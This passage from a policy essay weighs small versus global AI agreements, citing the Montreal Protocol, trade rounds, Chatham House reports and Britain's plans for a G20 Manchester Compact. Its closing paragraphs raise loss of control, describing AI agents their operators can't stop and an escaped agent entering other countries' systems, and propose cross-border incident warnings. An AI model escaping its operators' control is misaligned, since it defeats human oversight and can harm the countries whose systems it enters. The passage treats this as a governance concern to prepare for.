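Supporters of small agreements can point to the protection of the ozone layer. In 1985 a group of states signed a convention that required little more than research and sharing information. Two years later, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited ozone-depleting chemicals. It also restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that had not joined, which made staying out expensive, and every UN member has since joined. But conditions were unusually good, because a few companies made most of the chemicals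 and could develop substitutes.

Trade negotiations are a discouraging precedent. In the early 1990s, the economist Jagdish Bhagwati asked whether regional trade deals were building blocks or stumbling blocks for global free trade. Governments have since signed hundreds of regional deals, while the global round that opened in Doha in 2001 never produced the broad agreement intended. Economists dispute whether the regional deals caused this failure or made up for it, but the deals did give governments another place to negotiate.

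AI agreements among smaller groups of countries could help or hinder a wider one. *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, argued that middle powers increasingly recognised the need to cooperate and that Britain should help. Countries that already share test methods and a definition of a serious incident would have a draft agreement ready if the United States and China became willing to talk. But Fu Cong's complaint about cliques suggests that Beijing may resist a draft from a Western group, however sensible it is.

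A small agreement is more likely to grow if others can join it, if its methods are public and if outsiders gain something from joining. The Call and the Paris declaration are open, while a bilateral memorandum with an unpublished text is not, though the test methods it produces may spread more widely than the memorandum itself.

Waiting for a large agreement can also delay smaller measures. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the British government intends to seek international agreement on safeguards before it introduces dedicated AI legislation at home. If the G20 talks fail, Britain may reach 2028 without either an agreement or legislation. Australia is starting with domestic measures, and its planned incident rules could give other countries a working example.

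Both sides of this argument may overrate negotiation. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (March 2026) argued that rapid progress towards global governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the harm from inaction is too great to ignore. The events of that summer partly tested this claim. They led to declarations, an American accord and an Australian plan for a regulator, but did not change the US government's position on a global body, perhaps because the damage was too small. If the claim is right, small agreements are most useful as preparation, because governments in a crisis tend to adopt whatever plan already exists.

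### Britain's G20 presidency

Britain is making the next large attempt. Burnham told the UN General Assembly in September that he would put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency and work towards a single set of global principles and standards, as reported in B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026). Britain takes over the presidency at the Miami summit in December 2026 and will host the leaders in Manchester in November 2027, where Burnham hopes they will agree the Manchester Compact.

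On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office set out four guardrails for it. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI serves good purposes and is kept from bad actors. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the Miami meeting, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

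| | Call for Control | Paris declaration | Manchester Compact (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | Six states, ten companies, four civil society groups | G20 members |
| Testing | Mandatory before release, with outside evaluation | Common framework, with outside evaluation | Independent experts check developers |
| Incidents | Governments share reports | Signatories call for urgent results | Developers report quickly |
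| Institution | States should explore a new one | A role for existing networks | Absent from the four guardrails |

Washington objects most to a new institution, so leaving it out is probably wise, but that leaves open who would do the checking. One possible model comes from Britain's last G20 presidency. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis, reports that Burnham wants to follow the example of Gordon Brown, who brought the G20 together on financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. At the London summit in April 2009, leaders set up the Financial Stability Board, which is not based on a treaty. Its members write common standards, put them into national law and review each other's performance. An AI version could begin with existing institutes, but peer review is slow and depends on governments knowing what their own companies are doing.

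Burnham lacks the American support that was available in 2009, when the United States had suffered enormous losses and wanted coordination. In 2026 the United States opposes new structures, and the G20 normally works by consensus. Its members did adopt a declaration in Johannesburg in 2025 over American objections, so Britain could try for a text without American support, but that would leave out the government with the most influence over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

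Enikos lists divisions inside the British government among the other obstacles. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, had described in October how ministers struggled to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. The timetable is another difficulty. The Straits Times reported that Burnham himself accepts the world can't wait until November 2027 to act. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thought the timeline could shift dramatically, given how much had changed in the prime minister's first four months.

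In December, Krasodomski (2026) argued in the Chatham House proposal *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain can use the presidency to lead on global guardrails against losing control of increasingly powerful AI, but that it needs the United States and China to join. Loss of control is a promising subject for cooperation between the two. Although a race for commercial or military advantage puts them in a prisoner's dilemma, neither gains from an AI agent that its own operators can't stop, and each would benefit from hearing quickly about the other's accidents.

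Britain could therefore begin by promising to warn any country whose systems an escaped AI agent has entered. Keeping that promise would require working contact points and national rules that make developers look for such incidents. It would not require foreign inspectors in American or Chinese data centres, whereas limits on development probably would.
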